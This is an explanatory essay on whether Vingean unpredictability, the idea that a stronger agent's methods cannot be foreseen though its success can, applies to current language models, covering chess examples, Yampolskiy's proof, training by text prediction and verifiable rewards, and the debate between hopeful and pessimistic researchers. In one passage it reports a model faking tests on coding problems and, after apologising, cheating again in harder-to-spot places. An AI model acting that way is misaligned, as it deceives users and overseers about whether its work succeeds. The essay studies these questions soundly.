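# Whether Vingean unpredictability applies to current language models and reasoning systems

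## What Vingean unpredictability means and how to test for it

Vingean unpredictability is the situation of an observer who can predict that a more capable agent will reach its goal, but cannot predict in any detail what the agent will do to get there. An amateur playing a world chess champion, for example, has little idea which move the champion will make next but a very good idea who will win. It is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and science-fiction writer who met the problem while trying to write a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, later turned it into a claim about machines.

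Vingean unpredictability matters for AI safety because if nobody can list a system's actions in advance, whoever approves the system has to do so on other grounds. It is much less clear that the idea applies to language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, because they learned from text that people wrote, often reason in words that people can read, and have mostly improved incrementally. Testing whether it applies requires a version of the idea that a system could fail to satisfy. Most of the early writing on the idea is about chess, but it contains nearly everything needed to build such a version.

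### Vinge's story and Yudkowsky's chess player

Vinge never wrote the natural sequel to his published story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry). He advised other writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. He also drew a broader lesson about the future. In his view, someone as bright as Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and writers who imagine intelligences greater than their own are in something like the dog's position.

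Yudkowsky turned this into a rule for fiction, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. *Vinge's Law*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment, lists ways he thinks an author can cheat a little. The author can plant useful objects in earlier chapters, pick only puzzles the character can solve, and decree that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven noticed that a character can also solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author with enough time can therefore imitate a faster mind, though hardly a better one. Similarly, an observer with time and tools is in a stronger position than one without them, as discussed below.

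In October 2008 Yudkowsky moved the problem from fiction to forecasting. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, posted on the 24th, he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The next day, in *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would choose the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore a forecast about the final position, not about individual moves. He assigns more probability to a win for Kasparov than to a draw or a win for Mr. G.

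His other example is a drive to the airport with a friend in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, and does not need to know where the trip began, but is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. The passenger is confident because they know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets. They reach this prediction without simulating the journey step by step, as one would normally do to predict the motion of the planets.

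The example is imperfect because the friend need not be cleverer than the passenger, who could probably predict most of the turns with a map and the traffic news. Unpredictability can come from a gap in ability or a gap in information, and the passenger can't tell which from the turns alone. A coding agent that has read a million lines of software its user has never opened may be unpredictable only because it has more information.

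### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in a 1997 match (lecture slides, *Chess and Informatics*). Anyone who could say exactly where Deep Blue would move could make those moves and play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers built a player stronger than themselves, so they could not intuit its exact moves. They still knew the criterion by which it ranked positions, so they knew it would steer towards wins and away from losses. The same holds whenever one agent designs another. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that the designer has to approve the successor without knowing its exact future actions.

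A thought experiment in the same article shows that Vingean unpredictability is more than ignorance plus optimism. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. Anyone can do this in a well-calibrated way, meaning that moves given 5 per cent are played 5 per cent of the time. With twenty legal moves, giving each one 5 per cent is enough, though the forecast is useless. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. In any given position, the observer's forecast is therefore the same for both players. Yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue will sooner or later play one of the bad moves to which the observer gave a small probability.

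The difference arises because Deep Blue's choice carries information and RandomBlue's does not. Write $V(z)$ for the true worth of a move $z$, at which the observer can only guess. If Deep Blue plays $z$, its search has rated $z$ above every alternative, and that is evidence that $V(z)$ is high. If RandomBlue plays $z$, a random number came up, and the observer's guess stays where it was. In symbols, and for a Deep Blue whose ratings are worth trusting:

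$$E[V(z) \mid \text{Deep Blue plays } z] \;>\; E[V(z) \mid \text{RandomBlue plays } z] \;=\; E[V(z)]$$

The gap is widest for moves that the observer thought unlikely. To be chosen, such a move had to beat the observer's favourite and every other option, so it is probably much better than it looked. Arbital's contributors mention that the favourite may instead have been worse than the observer believed, but they judge that the surprise mostly points to a hidden strength in the move played. That seems right for chess against a proven champion, but it is a judgement about the usual case and need not hold every time.

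Vingean unpredictability would not arise for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the whole game and put all the probability on Deep Blue's actual move each time, so RandomBlue, which draws its moves from that forecast, would play exactly as Deep Blue does. Vingean unpredictability also does not arise in domains that are too simple. Most adults know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not play better. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* reserves the principle for "rich" domains, where either the space of strategies is too large for us to find the best ones, as in chess, or the known rules put no firm bound on what is achievable, as in geopolitics. By that standard, programming and mathematical research are rich, but much of what people ask of a language model, such as reformatting a table or fixing a spelling, is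 not.

### Three tests

The chess cases give three conditions that must all hold for an observer to be in a Vingean position. First, the observer is poor at predicting the agent's method, meaning the strategy or route by which the agent reaches a result. Second, the observer predicts the outcome well, which means that the predictions are made with some confidence and the agent reaches its goal about as often as predicted. Third, when the agent does something the observer considered improbable, the observer correctly raises their estimate of the agent's chance of success.

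The first two tests are not enough, because a pinball machine and a thermostat pass both. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can trace a pinball's path through the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end in the hole, and gravity is not intelligent. Another reader gave the example of a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A third reader explained how the pinball differs from Kasparov. The odds of each bounce are enough to calculate that the ball will drop, but to predict that Kasparov will win, one has to know that he is trying to, even given the odds of each of his moves. An odd bounce is therefore no reason to expect the ball to finish somewhere better, and odd behaviour from a thermostat, such as running the heating in a heatwave,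 probably means it is broken.

The direction of the change also matters. A player who picks legal moves at random will predictably lose, even though his individual moves are hard to predict, and each bizarre move makes the loss more certain.

An invented example illustrates the third test with numbers. A company asks a coding agent to make a slow web page load in under a second. An engineer who knows the software lists four strategies and assigns each a probability. For each strategy, the engineer also estimates how often it would work if chosen at random, and how often it would work if a capable agent chose it after studying the problem.

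| Strategy | Forecast that the agent uses it | Success if drawn at random | Success if a capable agent chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a database index | 60% | 80% | 89% |
| Rewrite the query | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Store results in advance | 10% | 50% | 92.5% |
| Replace the database with a flat file | 5% | 20% | 97% |
| Before any strategy is visible | | 71.5% | 90% |

The agent chooses the flat file. If it works like RandomBlue, the engineer's forecast of success drops from 71.5 per cent to 20. If it is capable, the forecast rises from 90 to 97, because such an agent would be unlikely to pass over the easy options unless it had found something in this particular system that makes the flat file work. The figures in the last column are made up, but they have to average 90 per cent when weighted by the forecasts in the first column. So if the strange choice raises the estimate, some ordinary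 choice has to lower it, and here choosing the index lowers it by one point.

In practice, an engineer is seldom sure whether an agent is capable or erratic. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent is capable, and so succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that it is erratic and succeeds only half the time. The forecast of success is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 per cent. Suppose also that a capable agent would choose the flat file in 2 per cent of such cases and an erratic one in 17 per cent, which gives the same overall 5 per cent as before. If the agent does choose the flat file, the probability that it is capable falls from 80 per cent to 32. If we keep the chance of success after that choice at 97 per cent for a capable agent and 20 per cent for an erratic one, the forecast falls to about 45 per cent. The same surprise, at the same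 5 per cent, now lowers the forecast instead of raising it. The third test therefore depends on how good the observer's grounds are for trusting the agent before the surprise. Those grounds were easy to establish for Deep Blue, but for language models they are the part of the test most open to dispute.

The third test is informative mainly on tasks where the agent has a real chance of failing. If the observer already puts the agent's chance of success at 99 per cent, that estimate has almost no room to rise.

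An output has to be more than improbable to be surprising in the sense that matters here. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that people find an observation surprising when it undermines the model they were using and suggests that something else caused it. Any particular sequence of fifty coin flips is extremely improbable, but almost none would surprise anyone. The exact wording of a language model's paragraph is improbable but unsurprising in the same way. The flat file is different because it makes the engineer wonder what the agent found, or whether it has gone wrong.

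### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the principle as a theorem. If he were right, there would be less need to test it. He gives a short proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

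This proof considers a person working alone, but it leaves out a condition in Arbital's statement of the principle, which says that the programmer of a superhuman chess engine cannot predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With a machine, the programmer can run a second copy of the program, which produces the same move when given the same position and settings. A reader of that article pointed out that one could even do Deep Blue's computations on paper, though it would take an absurd amount of time. Prediction is therefore impossible only given limits on the observer's time and tools. Observers of language models can use machines to run a model on the same task a hundred times and count how often it takes each route. They can use the counts to forecast its method even if they could not have carried out any of the routes themselves. Forecasting is harder when a task runs for days and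 depends on what other people, files and websites send back, because the observer then has to copy the surroundings along with the model.

The proof also establishes less than its conclusion suggests. The contradiction arises only if someone can predict every decision exactly. Someone who predicts nine in ten does not necessarily play as well as the superintelligence, because the tenth may be the one that wins the game. Even a weak chess player can foresee most forced recaptures. Yampolskiy concedes this point. His definition refers to predicting "precisely and consistently", and he says that statistical prediction at better than chance remains possible. He suggests as a rule of thumb, without deriving it, that the observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. For a system modestly better than its users at some things and worse at others, the proof is compatible with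 users being wrong about its methods half the time or one time in a thousand.

Another weak point in the proof is the step from predicting a decision to being able to make it. This step works for chess moves, because "knight to f5" is a complete instruction, but it fails for less detailed descriptions. The engineer above can predict that the agent will rewrite the query and still be unable to write that query. The proof therefore applies only to descriptions detailed enough to let the predictor perform the action, and most of what people want to know in advance about an AI system is less detailed than that.

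The converse of the principle is also false, since being unable to predict a system's method does not prove that the system is better than the observer. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital article on the possibility that an AI might search a part of the strategy space that humans handle badly, and so be unpredictable while being less competent than a human overall. This is one more reason to consider the outcome as well as the method.

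### Four levels and three moments

How predictable an agent is depends a great deal on how much detail one uses to describe it. Yampolskiy cites a similar result from physics. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied computationally irreducible processes, whose exact future can be computed only by running them step by step, and found that some become predictable once one stops tracking the small-scale detail.

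For a language model, it is useful to distinguish four levels of prediction. The word level is the exact text the model will produce. The step is the next thing it does, such as making an inference, opening a file or running a command. The strategy is its overall approach, such as using the index or the flat file, or trying proof by induction rather than searching for a counterexample. "Method" refers to this level. The outcome is whether the model reaches the goal it was set. On the drive to the airport, the four levels are the small movements of the steering wheel, the turn at the next junction, the choice between the motorway and the back streets, and the arrival.

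Vinge and Yudkowsky described cases where an observer can predict the outcome but not the strategy, so a test for Vingean unpredictability should look for that combination. Failing to predict a model's exact words is not evidence of it, because almost nobody can do that for weak models or strong ones. The reverse case, where the method is predictable but the outcome or purpose is not, also occurs. Arbital's contributors imagine finding an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, where an engineer could work out what the parts do without any idea what the machine is for. Similarly, a programmer may be nearly certain that a coding agent will begin by running the existing tests, but quite unsure whether it will fix the bug.

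Forecasting, following and understanding an agent's actions also differ in timing. An observer forecasts before the agent acts, follows while it acts, and understands afterwards, with the finished work and time to study it. Vingean unpredictability concerns only the forecast. Go professionals did not foresee AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, but they could make good sense of it later. Similarly, checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, and a passenger can follow a driver's route without having been able to name it in advance.

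A stronger condition, "strong cognitive uncontainability", covers all three moments. Yampolskiy quotes a definition from the same Arbital article, under which an agent wins by using options that people did not imagine, could not have invented, and would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. A system could be thoroughly Vingean and still fall well short of this. The difference matters in practice because a supervisor could still step in during the work if competent people can follow the system's method, even when nobody could have predicted it.

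### How a language model comes by its methods

Deep Blue found its moves with a search whose criterion its programmers had written down. Language models instead acquire their methods in stages, and each stage has a different effect on whether a person could foresee those methods.

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, most of it by people. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and puts a probability on every possible next token; the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Formally, training reduces the sum

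$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over the whole text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token to which the model had given 5 per cent adds about 3.0 to the sum, one to which it had given 60 per cent only about 0.5. To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This draw is one reason why exact wording is so hard to forecast, and in that narrow respect a language model resembles RandomBlue more than Deep Blue: a random number picks the word. At this stage the target is what somebody would write next. No part of it rewards the model for being right where the writer was wrong.

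A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use results it wrote down earlier. The text is usually in ordinary language, so a person can read it as it appears and may see the model's strategy before the outcome. However, the text may not fully reflect the process that produced the answer.

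Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes next. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests it must pass. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each with a chain of thought, and the program accepts or rejects the final result. The training procedure then changes the weights to make the tokens of accepted attempts more probable and those of rejected attempts less probable, and repeats this over many problems. Developers sometimes add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started, but otherwise the reward depends only on the result. A bizarre derivation, or even one that no human reader could follow, gets the same reward as a textbook derivation if both reach the right number. The target resembles Deep Blue's in this respect, since a win counted the same whatever the moves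 looked like. However, the attempts that RLVR selects from still come from a model that began by predicting human text.

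## Three answers to whether it applies to current models

Much of the disagreement about whether language models are Vingean is about which stage of training will matter more. One side thinks that predicting human text, which ties a model to the way people work, will keep its methods foreseeable. The other thinks that rewarding checked results, which creates no such tie, will gradually make them less foreseeable. A third, less familiar possibility is that current models fail the definition because too many of their surprises are mistakes.

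Most of the writers on both sides were arguing about how fast AI will improve or whether anyone can make it safe, rather than about predictability itself, so their arguments need some adapting.

### Methods stay human

The argument that methods will stay foreseeable goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns to solve problems mainly by predicting what people wrote, so most of its strategies are ones that people use.
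2. On longer tasks it writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, so observers can learn what it tends to try.
3. Models improve in small steps, so a new model mostly does what people have already watched its predecessors do, only better.
4. Someone who knows the subject and the earlier models can therefore usually foresee a current model's strategy.

Korbak and colleagues wrote a well-known defence of the claim about readable reasoning, though they also warn that readability is fragile. The usual source for the claim about small steps is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he added that developers constantly train systems to do impressive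 things, which selects against any system that holds back. He argued that people will therefore see a system do something a little less impressive before anyone has one that can design molecular machines.

Christiano was more tentative about methods. He found it plausible that models would learn much of how to think by predicting people, because the feedback comes so quickly, even if language is a very shallow record of human thought. He also thought it quite possible that AI systems would do science in a recognisably human way, even with very different minds. Since they are fast and cheap, they could transform the world before they needed any superhuman understanding of it. A thousand copies of a competent programmer might finish a job overnight that nobody expected to be done that month, using only methods any programmer could have listed.

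He put the chance at something like 50-50 that imitating human thought would still be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. He also did not expect human-like methods to last for ever. He thinks AI will eventually be wildly superhuman, and one difficulty he lists is that training may produce opaque models of the world far more efficiently than an automated version of human science could.

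*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) extends the point about human text, arguing that a large language model (LLM) simulates whoever wrote its training text, and that nobody of vastly superhuman intelligence has written any. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself at runaway speed.) A bigger model gives a better simulation, but that may just be an extremely accurate portrayal of an average person.

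The post also sorts the advantages of a smarter system by how hard they are to predict. It is easy to foresee that the system will work faster than a weaker one, make fewer mistakes, and reliably solve problems that the weaker one solved only occasionally. It is harder to foresee which problems it will solve that the weaker one never could, and harder still how its new abilities will combine or what a society of such minds would work out together. The author's generous guess is that a model could extrapolate from human text to about the level of a person with an IQ of 240. After that, developers would need something like a new internet, written by the simulated geniuses.

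Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, training text should grow in proportion to the size of the model. A model 2.4 times as large needs 2.4 times as much text, and each word takes about 2.4 times as much computation to generate, so generating the new internet takes 2.4², or nearly six, times as much computation as generating the first. In general, a $k$-fold gain takes $k^2$ times as much computation. If computing power has grown only $k$-fold in the meantime, each round takes $k$ times as long as the one before. The author admits to picking the assumption about computing power because it gives an interesting result. Slow rounds would at least give observers time to get used to each generation of models.

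The author says in a postscript that the argument is weaker in some of the most important subjects. In mathematics, simulated environments and perhaps coding, a program can check results quickly and cheaply, so developers can produce good training data without human writers. The author therefore thinks that vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before equally capable AI scientists. A commenter on the post suggested that an AI could build a narrow superhuman system, such as a theorem prover, and train a general model on its output. The author had already conceded that the argument fails if a limited general intelligence plus a set of narrow superhuman skills is enough for runaway progress.

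Others defend the link to human methods with fewer reservations. Quintin Pope, according to a reader's summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, holds that machine-learning systems already use processes much like human ones, and that training on human text makes the two more alike. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction, two of them from Yudkowsky and one from Christiano. Their conclusion is about safety, though, and it covers only systems that learn by imitation, not those that developers also train by rewarding results.

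### A passing stage

The other side can accept most of this as a description of a model that only predicts text, but developers also train models with RLVR. Because RLVR rewards only results, it makes an unfamiliar method more likely wherever that method works better than a familiar one. Some machine skills already exceed human ones, so human text may not contain the best methods, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving results. Over time, a model's success should become easier to forecast and its methods harder to forecast, which is the combination Vinge and Yudkowsky described.

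The weakest step in the argument is inferring unfamiliar methods from superhuman skill, because a machine can also beat people by working faster and making fewer mistakes.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation and that of brains entirely to reinforcement learning in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects future AI to resemble brains in this respect. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he writes that his pessimistic camp's extra worry is not about today's language models. Byrnes is therefore fairly close to Christiano on where current models get their competence, but he thinks the human-like stage ends when a different kind of system replaces current models. Current models would be on their way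 to becoming Vingean only if reinforcement learning is already having the same effect on them, which is a stronger claim.

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning to predict people does not cap a model's abilities at theirs. Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking shortly before the book came out in September 2025. When the host asked why the apparent helpfulness of chatbots should not give us hope, Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. In the usual version, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people went on to invent contraception. The analogy is mainly about goals, but it also bears on methods, because someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded would hardly have predicted contraception.

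The book's website lists some unwelcome surprises from real models on the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* One is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, often cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. According to one user, it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. This is a good example of a model getting a result by a route its user did not want, but it is weaker evidence of inhuman methods, since any programmer could think of faking a test.

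It also shows that "success" must be defined carefully. An engineer who sees a model edit the tests should become more confident that the tests will pass and less confident that the software works.

Defenders of the human-methods view can reply that reinforcement learning has changed models less than the pessimists expected. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) describes models as still "really nice and somewhat naive" despite growing pressure from reinforcement learning. But this is about their character, and a nice model could still solve a problem in a way nobody foresaw. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky also has a reply to the point about steady progress, which is that progress can look gradual afterwards, once people know what to plot, without looking gradual as it happens.

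### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) presents both sides in a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the despairing Doomimir. They are arguing about whether AI will do what people intend, but much of the argument is about methods. Simplicia thinks that language models do useful work by generalising from the reasoning steps a person would use. Her example is SayCan, which uses a language model to turn a request for help with a spill into robot steps that most people would have predicted: find the sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user.

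Doomimir replies that the model is playing a part. An alien actress could learn to speak English lines and dance as directed, but the director could not infer from this what she might do if she became much more intelligent. As an extreme case, he imagines training text that contains scrambled codes, each followed by the message it came from. A perfect predictor of that text would have to break the code, which no human can do. Simplicia grants this "in the limit" but points out that real models are learning about sponges, and are learning from data rather than by search. She also accepts that a model's obedience should break down somewhere on the way to an extreme superintelligence, and asks when, under what conditions and for what kinds of systems. Doomimir says this is an unwise question. If a search would find ways to kill you given unlimited computing power, he argues, you should not run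 it with less and hope that it doesn't find them.

I think Simplicia has the stronger argument about GPT-4, the OpenAI model they are discussing, at least when it comes to methods.

But GPT-4 came out before developers made RLVR a routine part of training, so her best examples are of models that owed much more to imitation. In Davis's follow-up, *The Standard Analogy*, she defends the claim that "We train for X and get X". Applied to RLVR, this claim supports Doomimir's position, at least on methods. If developers train for correct results and get them, the outcome is foreseeable, but the training doesn't specify how the model reaches it.

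Simplicia also mentions that base models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase. She argues that when models fail to imitate people, they also fail to do anything useful. If that holds generally, a model that departs from human practice has probably failed, and its strange behavior isn't evidence of hidden skill.

### A poor fit

Current models could therefore be unpredictable without being Vingean. No prominent writer seems to defend this as a position, but it follows from the definition, given some premises about current models:

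1. An observer is in a Vingean position only if an unexpected step by the agent raises the observer's forecast of success.
2. This happens only if the observer knows what the agent is aiming at and has strong grounds for thinking that it can get there.
3. Current models often fail in unexpected ways, so an unexpected step may well be a blunder.
4. On many tasks, then, an unexpected step should leave the forecast unchanged or lower it.

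The grounds for trust may have to be very strong. In the flat-file example, a capable agent would make that odd choice in 2 per cent of cases and an erratic one in 17. With the same success rates as before, and with $q$ for the engineer's initial probability that the agent is capable, the flat file raises the forecast only when

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.97\,q + 0.17 \times 0.20\,(1-q)}{0.02\,q + 0.17\,(1-q)} \;>\; 0.9\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)$$

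This requires $q$ to be above roughly 98.7 per cent. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure that the agent is capable should cut the forecast from 88 per cent to about 73. The threshold depends on how often erratic agents choose the flat file. If they did so in only 5 per cent of cases, being 95 per cent sure would be about enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small chance that an agent is erratic can outweigh a large chance that it is capable, because erratic agents make strange choices much more often.

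Knowing the agent's aim is a separate problem. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky could forecast a win for Kasparov partly because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve. A language model's aim is less fixed, since different instructions can make the same model play an assistant, a cat or a rock. One reader of Davis's dialogue objected that imagining an alien actress inside GPT-4, with goals of her own, confuses superintelligence with a superintelligent agent. That is probably the closest anyone comes to the poor-fit argument, though the reader was not discussing forecasts. The aim is easier to know when a user sets a definite task and a program checks the result.

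The argument rests on a distinction Yudkowsky drew himself, in a 2008 line quoted by Yampolskiy that contrasts the creative unpredictability of intelligence with the noise of a random number generator. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, gives some support to the premise about failures. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he disputes that written reasoning is as good as its promoters claim. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a premise about how often they blunder can quickly go out of date. It can also hold for some kinds of tasks but not others.

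### What would decide between them

The answers disagree about several matters of fact:

| Question | Methods stay human | A passing stage | A poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does learning from human text keep methods human? | Yes, even in much larger models | No, prediction alone teaches methods that people lack | Departures from human methods are mostly errors |
| What does rewarding results do? | It mostly makes existing strategies more likely | It produces effective strategies that the base model lacked | It produces odd strategies that often fail |
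| Does written reasoning reveal the strategy? | Yes, and it stays readable as training continues | Less and less as training continues | Yes, but the plan is a poor guide to success |
| Does steady progress make success on a particular task foreseeable? | Yes, and by familiar routes | Yes, but by unfamiliar routes | No, success remains patchy |
| Can experts foresee a machine's methods where it outplays every human? | Mostly | No, although they can foresee that it will win | Such cases say little about less reliable systems |
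| What happens after a step that informed observers thought unlikely? | Such steps are rare | Success is more likely than they had forecast | Success is no more likely, or less |

The dispute between Christiano's side and Yudkowsky's depends most on the effect of rewarding results. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* called reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself, a "wildcard" that might disrupt gradual improvement. If RLVR mostly sharpens what a base model could already do, the main challenge to the human-methods view fails. If longer training keeps adding working strategies that the base model never produced, that would support the passing-stage view.

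The question about unlikely steps is the most direct test of whether a model is Vingean and the hardest to answer. Observers would have to record forecasts of the method and the outcome before the model starts, revise the outcome forecast after seeing the method, and repeat this over enough tasks to collect a fair number of surprises. They would also need tasks on which the model sometimes fails.

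## Whether learning from human text keeps methods human

If learning to predict human text limits a model to human strategies, an observer who knows how people solve a problem has most of the knowledge needed to forecast how the model will solve it. Whether it does depends partly on what the training objective rewards, which can be worked out with simple algebra, and partly on what models do when the objective doesn't determine their behavior, which requires experiments.

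### What the objective rewards

Let $c$ be a piece of text that breaks off, and let $P(x \mid c)$ be the share of writers who would continue it with the token $x$. The model gives $x$ its own probability, $Q(x \mid c)$. Averaged over writers, the training loss at that point is the cross-entropy of the two:

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x \mid c)\,\log Q(x \mid c) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

$H(P)$ measures how much the writers differ from one another, and no model can reduce it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is never negative and is zero only when $Q = P$, so the best possible model produces each continuation of a text exactly as often as people do.

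Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" go on to write "Canberra" and 30 per cent write "Sydney". A model that matches those shares has an average loss of 0.61. A model that puts 99 per cent on Canberra and 1 per cent on Sydney is more likely to give the right answer, but its average loss is 1.39, because its loss is large whenever a writer chose Sydney. The shares can change with context. Hardly anyone writes "Sydney" in an encyclopaedia article, so the ideal model gives it a very low probability there.

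An ideal predictor of human text also uses each strategy as often as people do. If 60 per cent of programmers would fix a slow web page by adding a database index and 5 per cent would switch to a flat file, the predictor chooses each fix at the same rate. An observer could therefore forecast its method about as well as that of a programmer picked at random.

Real models only approximate this ideal, however, and the loss puts no constraint at all on contexts that never occur in the training text.

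### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky's examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* work much like Doomimir's scrambled codes. Suppose the internet contains lists where each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote "8,051, 83, 97" only had to pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that has just read "8,051" has to factorise it to predict the rest, which is much harder when the numbers are long. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to manage this with large primes, but he uses the example to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A less artificial example is the results section of a scientific paper, where predicting the text means predicting how the experiment turned out. Similarly, somebody may spend an hour writing a verse that the model has to predict on the fly.

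Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. One reader objected that almost any task, including chess and computing the digits of pi, leaves room for better-than-human performance, so calling a task harder than being human means little unless you specify the level of performance. Another argued that whether GPTs think differently from humans depends on how different the task is, not how hard it is. The same reader said that Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the weaker claim that being human is not enough to solve the task.

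Even the weaker claim shows that human text doesn't cap a model's skill. It is much weaker evidence about methods, because an observer who predicts a method is predicting what will appear in the output. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make. She may not be prone to those mistakes herself, but she makes them when she plays you, so anyone who knows you could have predicted her performance.

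The list of primes is an exception to this reply. A model that could complete it for long numbers would be doing something on request that no person can do, even though the finished line would look like any other. The same would be true wherever a text gives a result before its inputs, or reports a fact that the writer observed but the model has to infer. In other text, a perfect predictor could use very strange computations and still write only steps that people take.

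A model's output can differ greatly from what it computes internally, as a recent chess experiment shows. Maia-2 is a model that predicts the move a human with a given rating would play, blunders included. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state with about 96 per cent accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move and contains about 8 per cent of the model's parameters. In new positions, at the lowest ratings, the retrained model chose the best move 82.8 per cent of the time, up from 14.4 per cent.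 Most of the information needed for the better move was therefore already in the internal state when the model played the worse one.

The experiment suggests that human-like output can depend on a small part of a model, and that a little further training can remove it. But Maia-2 already predicted the better moves for stronger humans, so the retraining brought out stronger human play rather than a non-human style. Jiao and colleagues also don't claim that language models work the same way.

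### Guessing the next word

The year before Yudkowsky's post, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models on the training task in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people read random passages from the web, guessing each token and seeing the right one before guessing the next. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29 per cent. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 56 per cent on the same dataset, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

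Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, though they were unsure whether tokenization was the reason.

Training rewards models for spreading probability sensibly across possible tokens, which is not quite the same as naming the most likely one, so a second experiment compared perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. (A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens by hand, so 54 participants saw two candidates at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model, and chose among eleven probabilities that the first was genuine. The researchers used these answers to reconstruct a human perplexity, which was worse than that of the smallest GPT-2. This result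 is less reliable than the first, because the scoring confused some players and the method heavily penalises poor calibration.

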